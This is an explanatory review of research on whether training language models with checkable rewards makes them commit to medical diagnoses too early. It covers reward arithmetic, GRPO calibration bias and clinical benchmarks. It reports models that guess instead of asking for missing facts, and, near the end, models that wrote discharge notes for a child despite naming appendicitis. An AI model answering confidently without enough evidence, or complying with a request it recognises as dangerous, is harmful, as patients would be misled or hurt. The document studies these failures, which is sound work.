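# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks cause premature closure in open-ended diagnosis?

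## Premature closure, and training on answers that can be checked

Premature closure occurs when a clinician accepts a diagnosis before the evidence is enough to rule out reasonable alternatives. Medical researchers have long counted it among the major contributors to diagnostic error. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now attempt diagnosis too. Many of them gained some of their reasoning skill from training that rewards correct final answers on problems a computer can check. It is an open question whether this training also makes models settle on an answer too early, and whether that tendency carries over to medicine.

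*Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes a 61-year-old man who went to his primary care physician after a month of burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The pulses in the foot were intact. The physician attributed the symptoms to peripheral neuropathy, damage to the nerves of the limbs, and referred him to a podiatrist, but the man never went. He returned to the physician four more times and visited urgent care twice, and each time the clinicians repeated the diagnosis and the referral without documenting a full examination of the leg. After two months he arrived at an emergency department with a dusky lower leg and no palpable pulse. A scan showed a complete blockage of an artery in the thigh. Surgeons bypassed the blockage, but he developed infections and lost the leg above the knee.

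Neuropathy was plausible because it explains burning and numbness. The error was in the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could still explain the findings. Arterial disease belonged on that list (Etchells cites a figure of 15% among primary care patients with foot pain), and settling on neuropathy without considering it was premature closure. Anchoring is a separate error, which means giving too much weight to a first impression when later evidence arrives. This man's pain got worse and stayed in one foot, whereas neuropathy usually causes pain on both sides, yet the diagnosis did not change. Search satisficing means ending the search for information after finding one plausible explanation, and the visits without a full leg examination look like an example.

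The three are hard to separate in practice. Etchells writes that anchoring makes premature closure worse. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) sorted students' mistakes by cause in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, and counted confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports one's first idea) as part of premature closure. "Early commitment" is a convenient umbrella term for settling on an answer too soon, in a person or a model.

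### Diagnosis as a stopping problem

The Betsy Lehman Center (2023), a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, defines premature closure as accepting a diagnosis before it has been "fully verified". Taken literally, this definition would mean that nearly every clinician is guilty of premature closure. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, argues that certainty is unattainable and that clinicians need only reduce uncertainty enough to make good decisions about care. On this account, the clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and asks whether the information is sufficient. If it is not, the clinician repeats the process.

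Decision theorists call this a stopping problem. At each step one can gather more evidence, at some cost, or commit. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) describes the classical approach, in which the best strategy has the lowest total expected cost. A further test is worth doing when the expected gain from better decisions exceeds the expected cost of the test. Calculating this requires the prior probability of each disease, how informative each test is and what it costs, and the cost to the patient of every pairing of treatment and disease, including wrong pairings.

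Some invented numbers show how this works for the man with the painful foot. Suppose arterial disease causes 100 units of harm if missed and 10 if treated in time, and a test that settles the matter causes 2. If the probability of arterial disease is 15%, committing to neuropathy without the test has an expected harm of 0.15 × 100 = 15. Testing first has an expected harm of 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.5, so stopping would be a bad mistake. If earlier findings had already lowered the probability to 1%, the expected harm would be 1 without the test and 2.1 with it, so stopping would be right.

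Stopping early is sometimes correct, because committing to a diagnosis is premature only if more evidence would have been worth the risk and delay of getting it. The National Academies describe a decision analysis for a 90-year-old man with a new lung nodule. Because a biopsy was dangerous and cancer was likely, his radiation oncologists were comfortable treating him without one. In emergencies such as a torn aorta, delay can do more harm than unnecessary treatment, so the threshold for treating is low. Unnecessary tests also do harm, both directly and through false positives that lead to more tests.

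### How training on checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts with a language model that can already write plausible text and a set of questions with known answers. The model writes several attempts at each question, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A short program then compares each final answer with the reference, runs the submitted code against tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker. Each attempt gets a score, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the passing ones more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of questions.

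Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, GRPO or PPO. GRPO scores each attempt against the others for the same question. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. These differences, usually after rescaling, determine how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each attempt. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model has nothing to learn from them. PPO instead trains a second component to predict the reward, then adjusts the probability of each attempt according to how far its reward was above or below the prediction. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the model.

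The check can be simple. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a small model on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward function a few lines long. A response in the wrong format scored −1, a wrong option letter 0 and the right letter 1. They gave the model no worked examples of medical reasoning, and the reward did not depend on the quality of its reasoning.

Mathematics and code suit the method because a program can check answers with little computation, and the result is hard to dispute. Lucky guesses are also rare. In the number game Countdown, which researchers use as a small test bed, the task might be to reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524, using each number once. One line of code can confirm that (467 + 524) − 55 works, and a random expression will almost never pass. Zhang and colleagues point out that lucky guesses are more likely on multiple-choice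 questions, because there are so few options.

### Where diagnosis differs

One of the questions in their training data describes a pregnant woman with burning on urination, gives her temperature, blood pressure, pulse and examination findings, and offers six options, of which the antibiotic nitrofurantoin is correct. The model gets no other evidence. A clinician who met the same woman would start from her complaint and have to decide what to ask and what to measure. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argue that case summaries like this can hide premature closure, since a test-taker who receives everything at once cannot stop gathering evidence too soon. They rebuilt 304 published hospital cases so that each opens with two or three sentences. The person or model making the diagnosis can then ask questions, order tests at a price, or commit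 once to a final answer. A second model holds the case file and releases findings only on request.

Feedback also differs. A program can mark every sum instantly, but a clinician may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong, or may never learn it because the patient went elsewhere. The National Academies warn that clinicians will treat an unknown outcome as a favorable one. A patient's recovery is also weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, because people can get better while being treated for a disease they don't have.

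A diagnosis also has no single correct form. "Bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" can describe the same patient and lead to the same treatment, so matching text can't reliably show whether a diagnosis is correct. Nori and colleagues had a model grade each diagnosis on a five-point scale written by physicians. They counted 4 or above as correct because the patient's management would remain largely unchanged. A patient may also have two diseases at once, and sometimes the most honest working diagnosis a doctor can give is a list of possibilities.

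In diagnosis, unlike in mathematics, waiting can provide evidence. Many diseases become easier to identify over days or months, and a disease that will affect several organs may begin with symptoms from one. Clinicians also sometimes start a treatment partly to see how the patient responds. The standard RLVR setup for mathematics gives the model no comparable way to gather evidence, and the model fails if it doesn't answer.

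The contrast is one of degree. A programming agent in training can often gather evidence by reading files and running tests before it submits its work, and a grading scale like the one Nori and colleagues used makes diagnosis at least partly checkable. But on all four points, typical RLVR tasks are at one extreme and a first appointment is near the other.

### Two meanings of "early"

Research on language models uses "early" in two senses that are easy to confuse. One concerns the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut this reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they made the model answer immediately, several times, and recorded how often it gave its eventual final answer. If agreement rises gradually, the reasoning plausibly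 contributes to the answer. If agreement is high from the start, the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, which they call premature confidence.

They classified a response as premature if the rank correlation between agreement and position in the text was below 0.4. This correlation measures whether agreement rises through the text, so a response can also be classified as premature when the model immediately finds the correct answer to an easy question.

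The other sense is relative to the evidence. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, broke 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and showed them to models one at a time. Each case came with ten candidate diagnoses. After every observation the model either waited or gave an answer it could not take back. For each case the researchers marked a point *t*\*, the first turn at which the evidence so far was compatible with only one candidate:

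*t*\* = min { *t* : *C*(*t*) = {correct diagnosis} }

Here *C*(*t*) is the set of candidates not yet ruled out after turn *t*. An answer before *t*\* is a premature submission even if it is right, while a wrong answer after *t*\* is a different kind of error. Because *t*\* depends on which nine alternatives are on the list, and a real differential has no fixed length, it is best treated as a workable proxy for "enough evidence".

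A model can settle on an answer before it reasons, or submit one before it has enough evidence, and either can happen without the other. If a model has all the evidence from the start, clinicians would not call it premature closure when the model settles on an answer before writing any reasoning. A model may also reason at length and still answer before the decisive test result arrives. This second case is common. When Feng and colleagues switched on thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, seven models submitted prematurely in 94% to nearly 100% of cases. Longer reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model has waited for enough information.

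### Confidence and the decision to answer

Overconfidence is less closely linked to early answers in language models than in people. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) attributes premature closure in people to something like overconfidence, namely the confidence physicians attach to an early, biased hypothesis. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses premature closure as a worked example of why the link is looser in language models.

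They separate two things a model can get wrong. Its confidence in a diagnosis should match how often such diagnoses turn out to be correct, which is called calibration. Its choice to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or pass the case to someone else should reflect the expected value of each action. A model can get either one wrong alone. It may have low confidence in its diagnosis and answer anyway, because its training favors being responsive. A perfectly calibrated model that is 70% sure can also answer too soon, if a cheap test would have resolved the remaining uncertainty. Hu and colleagues add that a model that systematically favors common diseases over plausible rarer ones may also have a problem with the range of diagnoses it produces.

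Feng and colleagues found cases of the opposite mismatch, in which models had enough evidence and gave the correct diagnosis a high probability but kept waiting.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure as giving an answer or clinical guidance when clarification, abstention, escalation or refusal would have been safer. This definition describes the model's behavior without specifying how confident the model was. If the model answers because it is overconfident, better calibration should help. If its confidence is already low and it answers anyway, better calibration will change little, and training has to change how it chooses between answering and asking. Hu and colleagues offer their framework as a way to locate failures and do not claim that miscalibration is the root cause.

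### Three claims and three views

The question of whether RLVR causes premature closure in diagnosis bundles together three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Training on checkable tasks produces early commitment.
2. Language models commit early in diagnosis.
3. The training is the reason they do.

The first two could both be true and the third false, if models would have closed early on patients without any such training.

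One view is that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks causes premature closure, because rewarding only correct final answers teaches a model to commit to an answer early. A second is that early commitment has other causes, such as the text the model first learned from, its size, later training to be helpful, or gaps in its medical knowledge. A third is that checkable rewards can encourage or discourage early commitment, depending on whether they give credit for abstaining, asking questions or reporting uncertainty honestly.

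## The view that checkable rewards teach models to commit early

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, when they should. They introduce this large test with the example of a dog's owner who asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give. The vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but the owner hasn't stated the dog's weight, so the chatbot should ask for it. They found that after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), models abstained less often in cases where they should have. They hypothesize that optimizing for a "clear-cut verifiable reward signal" unduly influences how a model handles uncertain or unanswerable questions. They also suspect that a misspecified reward biases reasoning models toward definitive, confident responses.

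The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes a version of the hypothesis that is closer to diagnosis. It suggests that sparse checkable rewards may encourage "determinacy under weak evidence", which roughly describes premature closure.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The reasoning behind the hypothesis is mostly arithmetic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, then:

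expected score for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

At 50% confidence, answering earns 0.5 on average. At 1% it earns 0.01, which is still more than nothing, so guessing always wins.

Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the test-taker might have. Each question has finitely many plausible responses and at least one of them earns the point, so at least one must have a nonzero chance of earning it, while an abstention has none. A request for clarification also gets no points, so asking for the dog's weight scores the same as recommending a fatal dose.

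They mainly criticize benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered nearly all of a set of short factual questions and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers who choose data and algorithms by accuracy will therefore tend to produce models that guess. However, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

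The effect is direct in RLVR because the score is the training signal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the reward penalizes abstaining and answering wrongly equally, which gives the model an incentive to guess.

GRPO, for example, compares the score of each attempt at a question with the average for the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which four are right, three are wrong and one is "I don't know". If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.5. The wrong answers and the abstention are all 0.5 below average, so the algorithm penalizes the abstention as much as an error. If this happens over thousands of questions, abstentions should become rare.

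One exception is that GRPO makes no update from a group in which every attempt fails, so it does not discourage abstaining on questions that are truly beyond the model. This exception applies less often in multiple-choice training than in mathematics, because lucky guesses are more common. With six options, a model that picks at random will get at least one of eight attempts right about 77% of the time, and GRPO will reinforce the lucky pick. On this argument, medical multiple-choice questions should teach guessing more effectively than mathematics does.

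### When the model can wait

The argument so far compares answering with never answering. Premature closure means answering now when one could answer later, and the same reward can encourage a model to wait.

Suppose a patient has three candidate diagnoses, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The model can name the leading one now, for an expected reward of 0.5, or say "I don't know", for 0. Suppose also that a free test would leave one diagnosis at 90% and the other two at 5% each. For these numbers to be consistent, the test must point to the current leader about 53% of the time, to the second diagnosis 29% of the time and to the third 18%. In each case the model can then name the diagnosis the test points to and be right 90% of the time, so waiting for the test raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9.

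This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Free evidence can't lower the expected score of a model that uses it properly, because the model could always ignore the evidence and give its original answer. A reward of 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 otherwise therefore discourages premature closure if tests are free and the model can order them. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it covers responses to a single prompt, with no later steps.

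So the reward alone does not produce premature closure, and anyone who blames the training has to identify another cause within it. One candidate is a penalty for each turn. If ordering the test carries a penalty of *c*, waiting is worth 0.9 − *c*, and the model should answer at once when *c* is above 0.4. This penalty produces premature closure only if it is larger than the test's real burden on the patient.

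A length penalty could have the same effect by accident. Suppose developers deduct 0.1 for every hundred words to save computing time, and ordering the test, reading the result and thinking again takes five hundred words. The deduction of 0.5 outweighs the gain of 0.4, so the model does better by answering immediately. But RLVR doesn't require a length penalty. If anything, the original form of GRPO has the opposite bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) cites an earlier finding that one of GRPO's terms pushes models toward longer outputs.

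A model can also fail to learn to wait even when waiting carries no penalty. The algorithm can only reinforce what the model tries, so if all eight attempts name a diagnosis immediately, they provide no evidence that waiting yields a reward of 0.9. A model that starts training with a strong habit of answering at once may keep it.

### Training on complete cases

When a model never learns to wait for more information, the most common reason is that its training problems, like most in mathematics, include all the necessary information from the start.

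In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) introduce OncoRounds, a test in which models must request clinical data on patients with blood cancers before committing to a diagnosis. They found that models requested too little data, and suggest that one reason may be training mostly on complete cases, "where active information gathering is never modeled". They compare the models to novice clinicians and note that medical education also relies on complete cases.

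Under this complete-case hypothesis, a model trained only on complete problems gets no practice in noticing that something is missing, and giving an answer is always right during training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes how such a model, given an incomplete problem, can invent the missing conditions and carry on. The clinical equivalent would be assuming that an artery was open because nobody had mentioned the pulses.

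The hypothesis is weak evidence against RLVR in particular, though. Braitsch and colleagues didn't train any models, and they propose an effect that "may further amplify" two other problems, namely losing track of information in long contexts and doing worse over many turns. The hypothesis also applies to earlier training, because textbooks and published case reports present finished cases too, and models are trained on many of them before any reinforcement learning begins. Nor is it a reason to blame checkable rewards themselves. Coding agents also train on checkable rewards, but they practice gathering evidence, so if the hypothesis is right, they should learn to wait before committing to an answer.

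### How GRPO can exaggerate confidence

A separate argument concerns a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average score, the standard version divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / (std(*r*) + ε)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, *A*ᵢ, is the advantage, which determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages the attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that when attempts are marked right or wrong, the standard deviation is largest when the marks split evenly and zero when all the attempts get the same mark.

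Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is fairly harmless on a question with one fixed answer. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if a fraction *p* of attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each failing one −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When one attempt in eight passes, these are about 2.65 and −0.38, compared with 0.875 and −0.125 without the division. The division roughly triples both, so a rare success (including a lucky one) changes the model more, but it doesn't change which attempts the algorithm favors.

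The problem arises when the same question can have different outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec studied models that state the probability of an event and are rewarded with the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Normally, a model's expected reward is highest when it states the true probability.

An example shows how the division spoils this. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and a group of three attempts states 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The standard deviation of their scores is about 0.10 if the event happens and about 0.45 if it doesn't.

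| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.09 | +0.44 |

Without the division, the algorithm reinforces the calibrated guess of 0.7 and discourages 0.9. The division reverses this because dividing by 0.10 inflates the small gain from overconfidence when the event happens, while dividing by 0.45 shrinks the large loss when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias is negligible while a model's guesses are spread evenly over all probabilities. It appears as the guesses gather on one side of 0.5 and grows as they become more extreme, and the larger bias then makes them more extreme still.

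They tested this in two experiments, comparing standard GRPO with PPO, with GRPO without the division, and with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide. The first experiment used 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes", and a minimal model that could only pick a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments using CRISPR, a gene-editing technology. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

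| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the simulation, GRPO trained the model to state the lowest available probability for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and the highest for every category with a true rate above 0.5. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so it hardly differed between the algorithms, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

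Diagnosis from early findings resembles these tasks because two patients with the same symptoms can have different diseases. If developers used standard GRPO and this reward to train a model to estimate the probability of a disease from a first visit, its estimate could drift toward 99% when the true probability was 70%. Another test would then appear to add little.

However, this explains little of the early commitment in today's models. These experiments rewarded models by scoring their stated probabilities, whereas most RLVR marks answers right or wrong on questions with fixed answers. Models trained with PPO stayed well calibrated on the same data. Kirichenko and colleagues saw abstention fall after RLVR in a model trained with PPO, so GRPO's division can't have caused that fall. The division is also easy to remove. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a system for training forecasting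 agents, omits the division because it generally shifts the probability the model learns to report, and includes a proof of this.

Models can also become overconfident on ordinary reasoning tasks, apparently through a different mechanism. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that during GRPO training a model assigned increasing probability to the words it wrote, even in wrong solutions. The paper attributes this partly to GRPO giving every word in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not that word contributed to the result. This training is closer to how developers train reasoning models than the gene experiments are, but the finding concerns the model's certainty about its wording, which is different from a decision to stop investigating.

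### Carrying the habit to other tasks

Diagnosing a patient differs from solving RLVR training problems because the model may be able to ask questions, and a wrong answer may do far more harm than a delay. So even if RLVR teaches a model to answer its training problems at once, people who hold this view must also claim that the habit persists when the conditions change.

Proponents of this view have some reasons to expect early commitment to carry over to diagnosis. A model uses the same parameters for mathematics and medicine, so an update that makes "I don't know" less likely after an equation can also make it less likely after a list of symptoms. Users also rarely say how much a mistake would cost, so the model has little information to distinguish a consultation from an exam. Kalai and colleagues, who describe models as "always in exam mode" in the 2026 version of their paper, point out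 that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while developers mostly evaluate models with exams.

That phrase somewhat overstates their own results. When they told four frontier models how the scoring worked, the models abstained more as the stakes rose, so instructions do affect the habit. But the models still answered too often, and under the heavier penalties for errors, all four would have scored better by never answering.

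Damani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on persistence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. Only a right answer earned a reward, so guessing was the model's best policy even when it had no relevant evidence. On six other sets of questions, the model's accuracy was about the same after training as before (53.9% against 53.3%), but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On the training task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy improved.

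One would expect this pattern if training raised the model's confidence on all tasks but its accuracy only on the training task. But the increase is small, and the model was badly overconfident before any reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues also measured the confidence the model stated after answering, on questions where it couldn't request more information, so their results can't show whether it would have ordered another test.

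## The view that early commitment has other causes

The small model that Damani and colleagues trained was badly overconfident before reinforcement learning began, so its overconfidence must have had an earlier cause. On the second view, this is typical, and models commit early because of the text they learned from, the way developers taught them to respond to users, or the way they handle long conversations. Some evidence also suggests that training on checkable answers helps, because models trained this way deliberate for longer and reconsider more.

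### How the reward can encourage second thoughts

A reward for right answers also reinforces whatever helps a model reach them. Suppose that in half of its attempts at a hard problem, a model stops at its first idea and passes 30% of the time, while in the other half it checks that idea against alternatives and passes 50% of the time. The average score is 0.4, and the attempts with checking score 0.1 above that on average, so GRPO would make checking more common. By this argument, RLVR reduces a kind of premature closure, at least in a model's written reasoning.

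*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reasoning improves calibration. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of factual trivia and four sets of harder multiple-choice problems, 1,000 from each. After answering, each model placed its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

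The reasoning models did better than the chat models on all three measures in 33 of 36 comparisons. The measures were calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy; the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong); and AUROC, the chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one. On one trivia set, a Qwen chat model and a reasoning model from the same family were about equally accurate (72% and 73%), but their calibration errors were 0.129 and 0.042. The chat model claimed about 85% or 95% confidence on more than four fifths of the questions. The published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical throughout, probably because of a copying error, so the count of 33 may be slightly off.

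Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at eleven points and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved as the text went on, while the chat models' showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse. The researchers then had another model delete the detours from one reasoning model's text, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. Its calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). So the improvement in calibration seems to come from considering alternatives.

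Chat models also improved when Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of slow reasoning. The calibration error of one, GLM-4, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training. This is good evidence that slow reasoning improves calibration but weaker evidence that RLVR does, since the models improved without it. The model whose detours were deleted had itself learned to reason by imitating another model's text, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Every question included all the necessary information, so none of these results show whether a model would ask for a missing fact.

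### When more thinking makes overconfidence worse

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where scientists label their confidence in each finding as low, medium, high or very high, and asked models to supply the hidden labels. For one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they varied the thinking budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model can use to reason.

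With no thinking, the model's labels were on average 6% more confident than the scientists'. With a budget of 384 tokens, they were 21.3% more confident. The figure rose similarly, from 15.6% to 35.6%, when the model judged how strong the evidence was that various substances and exposures cause cancer. On the climate statements, accuracy suffered mostly at middling budgets. It first rose from 41.7% to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

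Yoon and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their own answers and checked whether the answers were right, whereas Lacombe and colleagues asked models to guess how sure a group of scientists had been. A model could overestimate the scientists' certainty while having low confidence in its own guess, and Lacombe and colleagues' test wouldn't detect that low confidence. They also held the model fixed and varied its reasoning budget, while Yoon and colleagues mainly compared different models without setting how long each one reasoned.

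Where the designs overlap, the results mostly agree. Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, but this did not reliably improve calibration. The quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length, which would also fit Feng and colleagues' finding that models in thinking mode still submitted diagnoses prematurely.

Lacombe and colleagues got a much larger improvement from evidence than from reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% when it could search the web. Part of this gain may have come from searches that found the scientists' labels, which are printed in the published reports. Still, reasoning alone can't supply a missing examination finding, such as whether a painful foot has a pulse.

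### Reasoning models against physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*, that reasoning models diagnosed well, even from little information. One might expect the opposite if RLVR made models close prematurely in general. They tested OpenAI's o1 series, the company's first models trained to reason at length before answering. One experiment used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from a model. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

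| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. In another experiment, o1-preview, an early version of o1, gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of 70 difficult published cases, compared with 72.9% for the older GPT-4.

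Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model had only the information available to the physicians at the time. According to an earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the records included a presumptive diagnosis even at triage. Later they also included the emergency physician's history, examination, test results and written decision-making, and finally the admitting team's assessment and plan. Other people had already chosen what to ask and which tests to run, and had often written down what they suspected.

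The task also didn't require the model to commit. The right diagnosis can be third on a list of five even if the model would have acted on the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, describes the task as giving a second opinion rather than making decisions in real time. In a separate set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of diagnoses too dangerous to miss that appeared on the first list, which is closer to a measure of premature closure. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly better than for GPT-4 or the physicians.

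Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave ten models the records of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans and laboratory results. Judged against panels of specialists, all ten scored higher on average than the diagnoses the ward doctors had recorded. GPT-5.1 with its reasoning set to high scored best, but the scores of all ten were within 15% of one another. The researchers left out patients who lacked an essential investigation, such as those with suspected pneumonia and no chest X-ray, so the models had little opportunity to stop too soon.

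In a more demanding comparison, *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain into a test. The model starts with the triage record and the patient's history, orders examinations and tests that each have a price, and decides when to give its diagnosis. Four emergency physicians in China worked through some of the same cases, and the researchers kept 307 of their attempts. On a five-point scale, the physicians averaged 2.70 and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 3.41. The model missed 24.8% of the time-critical conditions, such as heart attacks, while the physicians missed 33.6%.

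It did this with a median of four steps and $105 of tests, compared with eight steps and $613 for the physicians, so a short investigation is not enough to show premature closure. However, the physicians were at a disadvantage because they read machine-translated cases in an unfamiliar system. They also differed widely from one another. Wu and colleagues compared general-purpose models with models adapted to medicine, but they did not compare reasoning models with others.

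Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, compared reasoning models with others. They gave 21 models 29 standardized cases in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information, but failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, another report on the study, says reasoning models did slightly better than the others.

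These results count against the claim that RLVR makes models worse diagnosticians overall. RLVR could still cause premature closure, because a model can gain more from better reasoning than it loses by stopping early. Reasoning models also differ from older ones in many ways besides this training.

### Training to be responsive

One rival explanation is that models learn to answer too readily when developers turn them into assistants. Developers first train a model on example requests and replies (instruction tuning), then reward the replies that people rate more highly (preference training). If few of the examples contain a clarifying question and raters prefer complete answers, the model learns to answer whether or not it has enough information.

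This explanation predicts that early commitment appears during instruction tuning, so chat models that have had no RLVR should show it too. If checkable rewards are the cause, it should appear, or at least clearly grow, during the later reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell during supervised fine-tuning, which fits the instruction-tuning explanation. Gai and colleagues found premature confidence in models before any reinforcement learning, which fits any earlier cause.

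A second prediction is that models will hold back where developers taught them to. Handler and colleagues tested five leading models on health questions that lacked important context. On average, the models answered inappropriately 81% of the time when nothing in the question suggested danger, and 19% of the time when there were signs of urgency. They suggest that training data and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) may represent urgency more strongly than missing information. A general habit of guessing, learned from mathematics, would not by itself produce such a large difference.

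They also found cases that look more like obedience than premature closure. A user described a five-year-old with signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Some models identified appendicitis as the leading diagnosis and wrote the notes anyway. Training a model to consider more diagnoses wouldn't fix this, because these models already had the right one.

None of this isolates preference training as the cause, because Handler and colleagues tested finished models whose developers had combined several kinds of training. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with preference training alone, RLVR alone, or both, and compare how often each copy asks for missing facts.

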